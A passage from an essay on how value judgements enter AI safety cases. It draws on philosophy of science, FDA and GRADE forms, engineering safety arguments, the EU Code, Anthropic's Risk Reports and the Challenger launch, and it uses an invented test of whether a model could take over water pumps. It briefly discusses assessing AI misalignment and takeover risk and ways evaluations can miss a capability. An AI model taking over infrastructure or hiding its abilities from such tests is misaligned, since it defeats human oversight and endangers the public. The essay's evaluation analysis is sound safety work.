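Another approach is to judge a value by whether it serves the purpose of the inquiry. Regulators need timely results in a standard form, so Elliott and Daniel McKaughan think that scientists comparing risk assessment methods should consider speed as well as accuracy. Intemann makes a similar argument about climate models. Their builders may have to give up some accuracy about global temperature to predict local rainfall better, and which matters more depends on what society wants the model for.

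Whether 300 trials are enough then depends on what the assessor is trying to find out. They may be enough to choose which of six models to examine more closely, because a later test can correct a mistake. The assessor probably needs more trials to tell a board that a model is safe to release, because a mistake there may go unnoticed until an attack.

Steel objects that this lets in too much. If an inquiry can have any purpose, a company could say that the purpose of its inquiry is to make money and ignore inconvenient evidence. Elliott reports three replies that he and Greg Lusk developed. First, people can often satisfy a practical aim without giving up accuracy. Second, those who do give it up usually defeat their own purpose, because science is useful only as long as it is reliable. Third, scientists have a duty of honesty, so if readers expect them to put accuracy first, they must either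 do so or make it very clear that they have not.

The second reply is weak against a developer that needs only one launch approved. The company could earn a good deal from an undeserved safety case before people stopped trusting it, and the loss of trust would also hurt other developers. Honesty is a better defence, because a board that receives a document called a safety case expects it to be about safety. A company that wrote it to get the launch approved would be misleading its own directors.

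Daniel Hicks would go further and ask which purpose ought to come first. Douglas reports his argument that drug companies undermine themselves when they distort research for profit, because the ultimate aim of their industry is good health. Shareholders might dispute that, but the aim of a safety case is harder to dispute because the developer states it in the top claim.

### The public's values

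An assessor could also set personal values aside and use those of the public or its representatives. This responds to de Melo-Martín's worry about people imposing their values on others. It also shares the democratic concern behind an argument for the value-free ideal that Brown takes from Lusk, but reaches the opposite conclusion. That argument claims first that no set of values should have undue influence on coercive political decisions in a democracy, and second that any values in the empirical case for such a decision have undue influence, so they should be kept out. Lusk and Brown both doubt the second claim. Brown suggests that the values of the majority, or those on which liberal democracy depends, may legitimately play a part.

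If an elected government had set the ratio at 19:1, the assessor would apply the 5% threshold and report that 300 trials were not enough, even if they privately thought the government too cautious. But governments have set very few such ratios, and an assessment involves many smaller choices that nobody will put to a vote, such as how to score a trial in which the simulator crashed. Brown argues that scientists cannot hand over all of these choices, because they are too many and too complex. A majority can also accept a risk that falls mainly on other people, including foreigners who have no vote.

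The first difficulty is manageable if the public's representatives fix the ratio and a few principles, and the assessor applies them to the details. For questions that no authority has considered, Elliott recommends forums in which experts, members of the public and interested organisations examine how values are affecting a field. Residents, water engineers and developers could meet once to discuss how to treat doubtful trials, and many safety cases could then use the answer. The difficulty about foreigners remains unless they take part too.

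### Shared conventions

Torsten Wilholt thinks a community's conventions should fix the balance between errors, because scientists have to rely on results they cannot check and so need to know roughly what risks of error their colleagues accept (Ohnesorge 2020, *The Limits of Conventional Justification*). There may be no uniquely correct balance, but everyone gains if the community settles on one. Wilholt defines bias as breaking such a convention to make a preferred result more likely.

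One of Wilholt's examples is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics that is harmful because it resembles the hormone oestrogen. Industry-funded researchers tested it on a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen and found it harmless. They could have defended the choice of rats as a value judgement, on the grounds that wrongly banning a useful chemical would be a serious mistake. Wilholt can reject the experiments without arguing about how serious that mistake would be, because the choice of rats broke the conventions of toxicology.

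Similarly, if evaluators had agreed that a claim of inability needs evidence from two independent teams, a developer that relied on one team's 300 trials would have broken the convention. Nobody would have to investigate the developer's motives to establish this, which is a considerable advantage over Douglas's rule.

Conventions do not by themselves prevent industry bias, however, because industry may benefit from them. Ohnesorge draws on Jacob Stegenga's criticism of drug trials, which proceed in three phases. By one estimate, companies leave 95% of first-phase results unpublished. Much of the evidence about harm is lost, including evidence about similar drugs, so researchers underestimate the danger when they begin later trials. A company that withholds these results breaks no convention, so it is not biased in Wilholt's sense.

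Wilholt has acknowledged that interests can distort conventions, but he held that any methodological choice trades the reliability of positive results, the reliability of negative results and the rate of definite results against one another. Ohnesorge replies that publishing the missing trials would make harms easier to detect without making benefits harder to detect. People can therefore criticise the present convention on empirical grounds, without deciding which kind of mistake is worse.

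AI evaluators could make the same criticism of a bad convention about trials. Suppose the convention required 3,000 trials by one team instead of 300 by each of two independent teams. The chance of missing a real ability would be about 0.2 instead of 0.04. A harmless model never succeeds by luck, so two teams would be better at finding dangerous models without causing more false alarms. Developers might still prefer a single team because rerunning old prompts takes few resources.

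Ohnesorge would keep conventions but treat them as provisional. Physicists once had to choose between mercury, air and alcohol for thermometers before they knew which expanded most evenly with heat. They agreed on a standard so that they could work together, and later tested the alternatives against one another. This seems the right attitude to the conventions for testing AI models, since those conventions are still new. Treating conventions as provisional helps less when two of them differ only in which mistake they make more likely, because testing cannot show which mistake the community should prefer to risk.

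### A standard lowered for revenue

The company that accepts a chance of up to 34% has let its commercial interest lower its standard of evidence. A second company might refuse any chance above 1% because it worries about the public's water. Both would be letting a contextual value affect the verdict, which violates the ideal of epistemic purity, but most people would object much more to the first.

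| Rule | Accepts up to 34%, for revenue | Accepts at most 1%, for public safety |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic purity | Wrong | Wrong |
| Values may set the standard but not count as evidence | The role is allowed, but ignoring harm to others is negligent | Allowed |
| Openness to criticism | Wrong if the company hides the standard or ignores critics | The same |
| Purpose of the inquiry | Wrong if the purpose is to find out whether the public is safe | Allowed, unless the delay defeats the purpose |
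| The public's values | Wrong if the public's representatives chose 5% | Wrong if they chose 5% |
| Shared conventions | Wrong only if a convention is stricter | Wrong if a convention fixes a different standard |

The first company's reasoning is wrong because it left out nine-tenths of the damage from an attack on the grounds that other people would bear it. Considering money was not itself a mistake, since lost revenue is a real cost of a wrong refusal and is already reflected in the 5% threshold. Someone could therefore accept that commercial values have a place in the decision and still condemn this use of them.

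The company's values play the indirect role that Douglas permits, so the company can be faulted under her rule only because of the moral argument behind it. She permits values in that role because scientists, like everyone else, have a duty to be neither reckless nor negligent, and a company that disregards most of the harm it might do to others fails in that duty. Under her distinction alone, a company could choose almost any standard that suited it.

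Anderson's test in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* is also weaker here than it looks. It treats the influence of values on research as illegitimate when they drive it to a predetermined conclusion. This would rule out a company that meant to launch whatever the trials showed. But a company that would cancel the launch after a single success has not fixed its conclusion in advance, so it could pass while still accepting a 34% chance.

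### The case for a simple prohibition

Defenders of the value-free ideal can reply that all these rules are too easy to evade. To apply them, somebody has to decide whether a value played the right role, served the right purpose or belonged to the right people, and a company that wants to launch will always find a way to argue that it did. A flat ban on contextual values avoids these disputes. Public bodies sometimes forbid officials to accept any gifts for a similar reason. Arguing about each gift would take time and favour the officials with the best excuses, even though many gifts would be harmless. Elliott's doubts about telling direct from indirect roles strengthen this reply, though he did not offer them as a defence of the ideal.

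Stephen John gives a related reason for fixed standards. According to Hudson, John worries that if standards vary with the context, scientists will "say one thing in Brussels, another thing in a journal", and confuse the public. On this view, the value-free ideal is worth keeping because it helps experts and the public understand each other, which is itself a social value. Hudson finds this ironic, but it is consistent, because people can have moral reasons for asking assessors to keep moral reasoning out of their assessments.

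Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga would make the prohibition less strict. They advise scientists to typically act as if science should be value-free, and to remove points at which different values would lead to different conclusions from the same evidence. They allow exceptions where moral or practical constraints require them. Brown objects that scientists can't know in advance when an exception will apply, so they have to keep consulting their values to find out. He also says empirical studies do not clearly support Menon and Stegenga's claim that public trust depends on value-freedom.

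Unlike a gift, an assessor's reason for finding 300 trials convincing is hidden from other people. An assessor who lowered the standard for the sake of revenue can say, perhaps sincerely, that the evidence was strong. Elliott's point about hidden motives therefore counts against a ban on values in reasoning as much as against Douglas's rule.

A ban is easier to enforce if it applies to something visible. For instance, a regulator could forbid the company to change the 5% threshold after the trials began or to tie the assessor's pay to the launch. If the company then accepted 11.8%, it would break the threshold rule whether it did so for its shareholders or for the engineers who needed the model. Such rules keep much of the simplicity that defenders of the ideal want. They fall short of epistemic purity in Biddle's sense, but come closer to the version of the ideal that forbids only the assessor's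 own values.

One drawback of the ban is that an assessor who discovered halfway through that the same pumps supplied a hospital could not demand stronger evidence on their own authority. They would have to ask whoever set the threshold to reconsider it. The ban would not stop the company from hiring the testing firm that misses 60% of real abilities. To prevent that, the regulator would also have to control who chooses the testers.

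## Documents that record evidence and judgement separately

A regulator can stop a company from changing its threshold halfway through testing only if somebody wrote the threshold down at the start. Several fields use forms that record such thresholds in advance and have separate places for what the evidence shows and what people conclude from it. These forms make many value judgements easier to find, but each has some entries that mix evidence and values.

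### Evidence in one column and conclusions in another

American law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use a structured framework when it weighs a new drug's benefits against its risks. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes this framework as a table with four rows: the condition, the current treatment options, the drug's benefits, and its risks together with ways of managing them. Each row has one column for evidence and uncertainties and another for conclusions and reasons. Reviewers then draw an overall conclusion from all four rows.

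Suppose a company has tested a drug on 300 patients and none of them had serious liver damage. The evidence column would contain that result and its uncertainty, since a true rate of up to about 1% would fit the data. In the conclusions column, reviewers might write that this is acceptable because the disease is usually fatal and has no other treatment. If the drug were for mild hay fever, they could copy the evidence entry word for word and reach the opposite conclusion. FDA does treat such cases differently, and may accept greater uncertainty about a drug for a serious disease that existing treatments do not address, and smaller trials if the disease is also rare, as long as there is substantial evidence that the drug works. This is Rudner's argument applied in a government form, and a reader can see that the difference comes from the diseases and not from the data.

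The columns separate evidence from judgement less than they appear to, because reviewers make value judgements before they fill them in. Reviewers enter the evidence they consider most pertinent, and that choice depends partly on which harms and benefits they think matter. The benefit row also covers the clinical importance of an effect. A trial can show that a drug lowers pain by 8 points on a 100-point scale, but not whether 8 points is an important improvement. Calling a drug "safe" also depends on values, since FDA counts a drug as safe only if its benefits outweigh its risks.

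FDA also collects data on which benefits patients find most meaningful and which risks they would accept. If 70% of patients in a survey would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death to walk unaided, that figure is evidence, even though each patient's answer was a value judgement. The survey can't show whether FDA should do what the 70% want. When nobody can tell in advance who would benefit, FDA would refuse a drug that did more harm than good across the whole group, even if some patients wanted it.

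A consultant who evaluated the framework found that it explained FDA's decisions well, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Benefit/Risk Framework Gets High Marks But Could Be Improved*. But the summaries were hard to find among the agency's review documents, so people who might have benefited from them may never have read them.

Panels that write medical guidelines often use GRADE, a method for rating evidence and turning it into recommendations. GRADE's evidence-to-decision tables have a row for each question the panel must answer, such as how large the benefits are, how certain the evidence is, how much people value the outcomes, and whether the treatment is affordable. The panel enters its judgement in one column, the research evidence in another, and any further considerations in a third.

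The row for certainty shows that a field labelled as evidence can still contain a value judgement. The GRADE Working Group, which maintains the method, recognises that panels can rate certainty with or without considering how much the outcomes matter. Suppose trials suggest that a drug prevents between 5 and 25 strokes per 1,000 patients. A panel that asks only whether the drug prevents any strokes can be very certain that it does. A panel that thinks the side effects are worth bearing only if the drug prevents at least 10 strokes will be less certain, because part of the range lies below 10.

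Both panels have read the same trials correctly. But someone who sees only "low certainty" may blame the trials, when the rating is low because the panel required a larger benefit. The panel can prevent this by writing the figure of 10 beside its rating. An assessor of the water utility trials could write "2.2%" in one field and "certain enough for a 5% threshold" in another.

### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

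Engineers have divided safety cases differently. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complained that people writing safety cases mix up arguments that a system is safe with arguments for trusting the evidence. The result is often long and rambling, with material added "just in case". Hawkins and colleagues proposed writing two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, with the evidence for them. The confidence argument gives reasons to believe the steps in the safety argument.

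An "assurance claim point" marks each step that needs such an explanation. The step may be an inference from sub-claims to a larger claim, the use of background information such as a list of hazards, or the use of a test result as evidence. The confidence argument for each step must give reasons to believe the step, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and show that those gaps are small enough to accept.

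Their example is again a hypothetical insulin pump. The safety argument is that the designers have dealt adequately with each hazard to the patient. The confidence argument covers doubts such as whether the list of hazards is complete and whether a word processor has corrupted the design document. Hawkins and colleagues answer the doubt about the word processor by noting that nobody has reported such faults in it and that tests of the pump itself would probably reveal any mistake in the document.

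For the water utility, the safety argument would be that the model can't take over the pumps, with the 300 failed trials as evidence. The confidence argument would include the fact that the trials shared prompts and tools, and the reasons for estimating a 0.2 chance that they would miss a real ability. A busy board member could read the safety argument first and then look up the reasons for doubting any step.

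The safety argument and the confidence argument each contain both value judgements and evidence. The pump's safety argument relies on a definition of "adequately safe", and the confidence argument has to justify that definition, which no test of the pump could do. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that nobody can close every gap in knowledge. Somebody must decide which gaps to tolerate by comparing the cost of closing a gap with the risk of leaving it open. For the water utility, the judgement about whether a second team of testers was worth the money would appear in the confidence argument, where a reader might expect only facts about the tests.

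The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group later added a third part, the conformance argument, which shows that a system meets a particular standard. The group warns that conformance is never enough by itself to make a compelling case. Keeping it separate is useful when a value judgement comes from a rulebook. If a regulator has set a 5% threshold, the developer can show under "conformance" that the system meets it, without appearing to argue that 5% is strict enough.

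The working group does not require a confidence argument for every step, and tells authors to concentrate on steps that are critical, unusual or hard to support. This keeps the document readable, but it also lets the authors decide which doubts most readers will see. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* similarly proposes separating claims about how people operate a system from the main argument, with links between the two. In the invented example, the separate part could contain the developer's claim that its staff would notice and block an attack on a utility.

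Hawkins and colleagues reported from preliminary experience that the split made arguments clearer and the core safety argument shorter. They reported no comparison of decisions made with and without it. Hawkins has since argued that better procedures for producing safety cases would improve them more than new notations and tools. That seems right for value judgements too, because people may not notice that they are making a judgement even when a form has a separate box for it.

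### Risk analysis and risk acceptance in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers estimate each risk and then compare it with acceptance criteria that include a safety margin. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and assess it again, or do not release the model. If they go ahead, they must also explain why in a report on the model.

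Developers may express an estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate form. The Code's examples include a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a rating such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. Some of these formats keep values out of the analysis much better than others. If an analyst reports a 1 to 3% chance of an attack costing between €50 million and €200 million, a reader who is more cautious than the company can apply a stricter criterion to those figures. If the analyst writes only "moderate", the reader can't tell how likely the attack is or how much damage it would do, and the score may already reflect the analyst's view of what is tolerable.

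However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to estimate clearly. An analyst who had to give a figure in euros might leave out anything without a price. Describing such harms in words would be safer, as long as the description included no verdict on whether they were acceptable.

The safety margin combines estimates with a value judgement. The Code requires it to allow for changes after the assessment, for weaknesses in the assessment such as poor elicitation, and for safeguards that fail or that users get around. Suppose a company will accept a model that succeeds in at most 1% of attacks, and the rate in tests is 0.4%. Forecasters expect better tools to double the rate within a year, but see a one in twenty chance that it will quadruple. The model passes if the margin allows for doubling,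 which gives a rate of 0.8%, but fails if it allows for quadrupling, which gives 1.6%. The forecast is a matter of evidence, but the company has to decide whether a one in twenty chance is worth guarding against.

If the analyst has already raised the estimate to allow for poor elicitation, adding a margin for poor elicitation would count the same doubt twice. A record could prevent this by listing what the estimate and the margin each allow for.

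Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin. Developers also tend to decide on each risk separately, without stating how the risks add up. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, a company could record the evidence separately from its judgement of whether each risk is acceptable, but still have no record of anyone judging whether the combined risk is acceptable.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

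Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began publishing Risk Reports in 2026. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these reports explain how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the company's safeguards fit together, and assess the overall level of risk. They also explain why the company does or does not believe that the benefits to the world justify the risks. Each report therefore contains both the risk assessment and the defence of the decision, though an author could still separate them within it.

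The policy is unusually candid in separating what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. A table lists dangerous capabilities and gives both sets of safeguards for each. Anthropic explains that it can't promise to meet the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because a developer that paused alone might leave the field to less careful rivals. Readers can disagree with this reasoning and still see that the safeguards Anthropic thinks would keep risk low differ from those it has promised. They might have missed this difference if the table had a single column headed "appropriate safeguards".

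Findings and judgements are harder to separate within a single sentence. The table below marks five statements from Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report*, an earlier trial of the format that covered the risk of Claude Opus 4 being misaligned and taking harmful actions.

| What the statement reports | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team and METR received all the text that the public version leaves out | Finding | An outsider could check it by asking them |
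| Anthropic asked both groups whether the omissions were appropriate | Finding | It reports a request, although the answers would be judgements |
| The review focuses on the state of risk in early summer 2025 | Judgement | Somebody chose the period, and no test could show that it was the right one |
| Edits after the review mainly clarified the existing situation and did not introduce new safeguards | Finding | A reader with both drafts could check most of it |
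| The risk is "very low, but not completely negligible" | Both | It combines an estimate of likelihood with a view of how much risk matters |

Most readers will remember the statement marked "both". To divide it, Anthropic would have to write one sentence estimating the likelihood of the harm, with a range, and another explaining why it considered that likelihood acceptable. A reader could then accept the estimate but reject the explanation. "Not completely negligible" is more than an estimate because, as Bloomfield and Rushby's method shows, whether a doubt is negligible depends on what would happen if it turned out to be justified.

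The reports under the new policy also mix evidence with judgement. In the first, Anthropic concentrates on a few "particularly salient" catastrophic risks. A risk may be salient because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or because people are talking about it, and only its likelihood is purely a matter of evidence.

Headings can also mislead. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview has a section called "Background expectations" under "Evidence". It covers experience with earlier models and possible sources of misalignment. That experience is evidence, but how far it applies to a new model is a judgement. Two people with the same experience could start from different expectations, as the assessors of the water utility trials did at 10% and 40%. A separate heading for starting expectations would make that judgement easier to see.

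Anthropic published another Risk Report in August 2026. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company organised the document by type of risk and, for each type, described the models' capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the overall level of risk. An unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview. These scores measure performance on the test, whereas Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a model that could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or at a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Comparing the result with the threshold requires an estimate of what a score of 62.8% implies about replacing a whole research staff. Anthropic also had to choose where to set the threshold, and it chose full replacement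 instead of, say, half.

Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A reader cannot tell from those words alone how much the estimate rose, or whether it is now above the reader's own threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most of the press led with this rating, but its writer thought another disclosure was more serious. For eleven months, Anthropic had run chats with contractors without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The writer could disagree with other journalists about what mattered most because the report contained the facts as well as Anthropic's ratings.

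But readers can use only the facts that the company includes. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, values the reports' transparency but points out that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic says that since April 2026, a trust that helps oversee the company has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers.

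### Disclosing value judgements

These formats all assume that readers benefit from seeing where someone made a value judgement. Elliott (2019), in *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment*, develops this assumption into a "value-management ideal", an alternative to the value-free ideal. He proposes that scientists should be as open as possible about value-laden judgements, make them in ways that reflect major social and ethical priorities, and let the people affected take part in discussing them.

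Elliott calls a judgement value-laden if evidence does not settle it and it has ethically or socially important consequences, whether or not the scientist thought about them. A tester who picked a simulator because it was easy to install would have made a value-laden judgement if another simulator would have led to a different decision about the release. This broad definition is useful for a record because nobody has to investigate the tester's motives before writing the choice down. It also makes the record very long, and Elliott accepts that scientists can't disclose every such judgement.

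Definitions are a good example of what to disclose. The US Environmental Protection Agency used a definition of "endocrine disruptor" that included anything that interferes with the hormonal system, while the World Health Organization and others counted only substances that cause adverse health effects as a result. A chemical can meet the first definition without meeting the second, so a report that merely uses the term leaves readers unsure what the evidence shows. "Take over the pumps" is similarly unclear, because it could mean sending a single unauthorised command or cutting off a city's water for a day.

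Elliott wants policy-makers and the public to become more comfortable with scientific disagreement. Two agencies reached different conclusions about the weedkiller glyphosate partly because they considered different evidence and used different methods, so their disagreement doesn't mean that either was corrupt or stubborn. He also recommends projects to find out why studies disagree. In one, American government agencies and university scientists worked together on bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastics. Many academic studies had found it harmful at low doses, but most industry-funded studies had not. He also wants to open up the bodies that write testing guidelines, because those guidelines settle many value-laden judgements in advance and groups with little money struggle to influence them.

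Openness lets readers redo an analysis they disagree with, but if they disagree about which data the scientists should have collected, they usually need a new study. This limit matters for safety cases. A critic of the water utility trials could replace the 0.2 with another figure in a minute, but could not work out from the record what the model would have done with better tools. Because of this limit, Elliott wants scientists to plan a study thoughtfully the first time and to make its value-laden judgements in ways that serve broad social interests.

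Disclosing values might also make people trust a scientist less. Elliott and colleagues tested this in 2017 with two online experiments. Participants read about an imaginary scientist who had either assessed whether BPA harms people or recommended a policy on it. In the six versions of each experiment, the scientist expressed no values, put public health first or put economic growth first, and concluded either that BPA was harmful or that it was not. Disclosing values tended to make the scientist less credible, but the effect depended on whether participants shared the values and whether the conclusion went against those values.

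In 2022, Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato published a repeat of the experiment on assessing harm. Their results better supported the idea that people care which value a scientist discloses than the idea that disclosing values generally reduces trust. Participants trusted a scientist who put public health first more than one who put economic growth first.

These experiments measured first impressions of an imaginary scientist, and a board that can question its assessors might react differently. Still, if people reward assessors who say they care about public health, as the results suggest, an assessor who cares mainly about the launch has a reason to say the same. Disclosing the judgement itself, such as a threshold of 5%, would be more useful because readers can check what follows from it without knowing whether the assessor was sincere. Lower trust can also be the right result, because readers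 ought to trust a conclusion less if the assessor accepted weak evidence for the sake of revenue.

### A one-page record for the water utility

The developer in the invented example could put its main judgements on one page. The entries below use figures from earlier sections, with invented names for whoever chose them.

| Input | Entry | Kind of entry | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot take over a water utility's pumps without human help | Choice of scope | Developer |
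| Meaning of "take over" | The model stops the pumps for at least an hour | Choice of definition | Testers |
| Result | No successes in 300 trials | Finding | Nobody (the testers recorded it) |
| Conditions | The same prompts, tools and testers in every trial | Choice of method | Testers' manager |
| Chance that all the trials would miss a real ability | 0.2 | Estimate | Testers, with both assessors' agreement |
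| Chance of a success by luck | 0 | Assumption | Both assessors |
| Chance of the ability before testing | 10% or 40% | Estimate | One assessor each |
| Release only if the chance of the ability is below 20% | A wrong release is 4 times as bad as a wrong refusal | Value judgement | Product team |
| Release only if it is below 5% | 19 times as bad | Value judgement | Board |
| Release only if it is below 1% | 99 times as bad | Value judgement | Residents' group |

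Applying Bayes' theorem to the starting figures gives 2.2% and 11.8%. The next table shows the decision for each combination of assessor and threshold, and how far the 0.2 would have to change to reverse it.

| Chance of the ability | 20% threshold | 5% threshold | 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% before testing, 2.2% after | Release, whatever the chance of a miss | Release, unless the chance of a miss is above 0.47 | Refuse, unless the chance of a miss is below 0.09 |
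| 40% before testing, 11.8% after | Release, unless the chance of a miss is above 0.38 | Refuse, unless the chance of a miss is below 0.08 | Refuse, unless the chance of a miss is below 0.015 |

A reader can find these limits using odds. Starting odds of 2:3, multiplied by the chance of a miss, must be below 1:19 to meet the 5% threshold, so the chance of a miss must be below 3/38, or about 0.08. Anyone who doubts the 0.2 can therefore check whether a different figure would change a decision. Using 0.3 instead would change none of the six decisions, while using 0.5 would change two of them from release to refusal.

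The record also helps people see what they disagree about. The product team and the board use very different thresholds, but both would release the model on the 2.2% estimate. They would disagree only if the estimate were 11.8%. Instead of arguing about how bad an attack would be, they could ask why one assessor started at 40%. They could also pay for a second independent team. If that team found nothing, five of the six combinations would lead to release, and the residents' group would refuse only if it believed the more worried assessor.

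None of this would be possible if the assessors had written "the model cannot do this". It would be only partly possible if the company had printed only the 20% column, since the model passes in both of its rows. Whoever designs the form therefore has some power over the decision. A regulator could limit this power by requiring the probabilities themselves, so that readers can apply any threshold they like.

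The column shows who chose each input but not why. The assessor who entered 10% may have had a list of similar models in mind, or may have wanted the launch to go ahead. If the company added a column for reasons, readers could check the list. However, an assessor who didn't realise the launch had influenced them would enter a reason that was honest but incomplete. The record separates estimates from value judgements on paper, and readers can't use it to confirm that the assessors separated them in their reasoning.

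It also leaves out choices that nobody noticed. Suppose the simulator ended every session after an hour because that was its default setting, and a model with the ability would need three hours to reach the pumps. All 300 trials would then fail whether or not the model had the ability, so the true chance of a miss would be 1 and the trials would provide no evidence. The assessors should have stayed at 10% and 40%, and two of the decisions to release in the table would be wrong. Yet every entry would look reasonable, and a reader would have no particular reason to change the 0.2 to 1.

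A blank field for "other choices that might matter" would help only with choices that somebody already suspected might matter. The developer would do better to show both the record and the simulator to people who did not build the simulator. A water engineer who knew that real attacks unfold over many hours might soon ask about the time limit.

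## Dividing assessment and decision between different people

A water engineer might notice the simulator's time limit because the engineer did not build the simulator and gains nothing from the launch. Many organisations extend this idea to the whole safety case by having some people judge the evidence and others decide whether to go ahead. In the early 1980s, American regulators argued about how separate the two groups should be.

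### Risk assessment and risk management

Companies complained that US federal agencies distorted the science on suspected carcinogens to suit regulations the agencies already wanted. Some proposed that a central panel of scientists take over the agencies' risk assessments. Congress ordered a study, and a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, delivered it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*.

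Under the committee's definitions, risk assessors determine whether a substance can harm people, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people take in, and therefore how large the risk is. Risk managers choose between possible regulations, considering costs, politics and engineering as well as the risk. In the invented example, producing the estimates of 2.2% and 11.8% is risk assessment, and setting the board's 5% threshold is risk management.

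The committee recommended that agencies keep a clear conceptual distinction between assessment and decision. Before deciding whether to regulate a substance, an agency should publish a written assessment that distinguished the scientific basis of its conclusions from the policy basis, and outside scientists should review the assessment before any major decision. But the committee did not want to move assessment to a separate agency. It thought assessors and regulators had to talk to each other, so that regulators understood what an estimate meant and assessors examined the options regulators were considering. It also thought a separate agency might cause delays and study substances other than those awaiting a decision.

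The committee also thought that assessors would have to make policy judgements wherever they worked, because they repeatedly have to choose between scientifically plausible assumptions. For example, to convert a rat's dose into a human one, they could assume that equal doses per kilogram of body weight have equal effects, or that equal doses per unit of body surface do. Surface area grows roughly as the two-thirds power of weight. For a 0.35 kg rat and a 70 kg person, the surface-area assumption therefore implies that the person is (70/0.35)^(1/3), or about 6, times as sensitive as the rat to each milligram per kilogram. If risk is proportional to dose, the estimated number of cancers is also about 6 times as high as under the body-weight assumption.

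The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted agencies to settle them in advance with guidelines for all substances, and to allow exceptions when the science on a particular substance justified them. A general preference for caution could influence the guidelines, but the economic importance of a chemical should not influence assessors' assumptions about it.

A regulator could write a similar guideline for AI. Suppose assessors had to assume a 0.5 chance that the developer's tests would miss a real ability, unless the developer had tried those tests on models known to have it. The less worried assessor's figure for the water utility would rise from 2.2% to 5.3%, just above the board's threshold, and the developer could lower it by trying the tests on such models. The 0.5 would reflect somebody's view of which mistake was worse, but nobody could have chosen it to help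 or hinder this launch.

The council returned to the subject in 1996 with *Understanding Risk*. The new committee still thought the distinction helped to protect scientists from political pressure and to keep the size of a risk separate from the cost of reducing it. But it thought a rigid distinction was a poor guide to decisions. In the 1983 scheme, assessors finished their analysis and then summarised it for the people in charge. The 1996 committee objected that a clear summary does not help if the analysis addressed the wrong question. It wanted officials, scientists and the people affected to discuss what to analyse before the work began, and again as results came in.

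If the developer in the invented example had consulted residents first, the residents might have said that they could manage without the pumps for an hour but not for a week. The testers would then have measured how long the model could keep the pumps off, instead of counting any stoppage of an hour or more as a success. Such consultation takes time, and it gives people with an interest in the result more chances to pressure the assessors. The danger depends partly on how much power the decision-makers have to punish assessors whose findings they dislike.

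### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Thiokol had to assess whether its rockets were ready, officials at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the contract, and more senior NASA managers decided whether to launch. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated the accident and reconstructed the evening from testimony and documents.

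The engineers worried about the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, because cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly. They recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier launch, when hot gas had leaked past some of the seals. The forecast was much colder.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, replied that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so the data did not show that cold was to blame. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their objections. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering,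 Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

No new test results arrived during that half-hour, but the decision-makers' representatives shifted the burden of proof in the middle of the assessment. Boisjoly told the commission that a contractor normally had to prove its rocket was ready to fly, but that night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. Doubts that would normally have stopped the launch were therefore no longer enough to stop it.

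The pressure may also have affected how well people read the evidence. When they argued about temperature, they compared only the flights with O-ring damage. The commission looked at every flight and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was (7 × 6 × 5 × 4)/(24 × 23 × 22 × 21), or about 1 in 300. This comparison would have answered Mulloy's point about the launch at 75°F, and NASA and Thiokol already had the data for it. It would not have proved that Challenger would explode, because O-ring damage does not necessarily destroy a shuttle.

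Marshall's officials told the commission that they had been testing a weak argument, as reviewers should. This is partly fair, because the engineers' charts were not persuasive. But the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Hard questioning can be either pressure or good criticism, so a better test is whether Mulloy and Hardy would have questioned a recommendation to launch just as hard.

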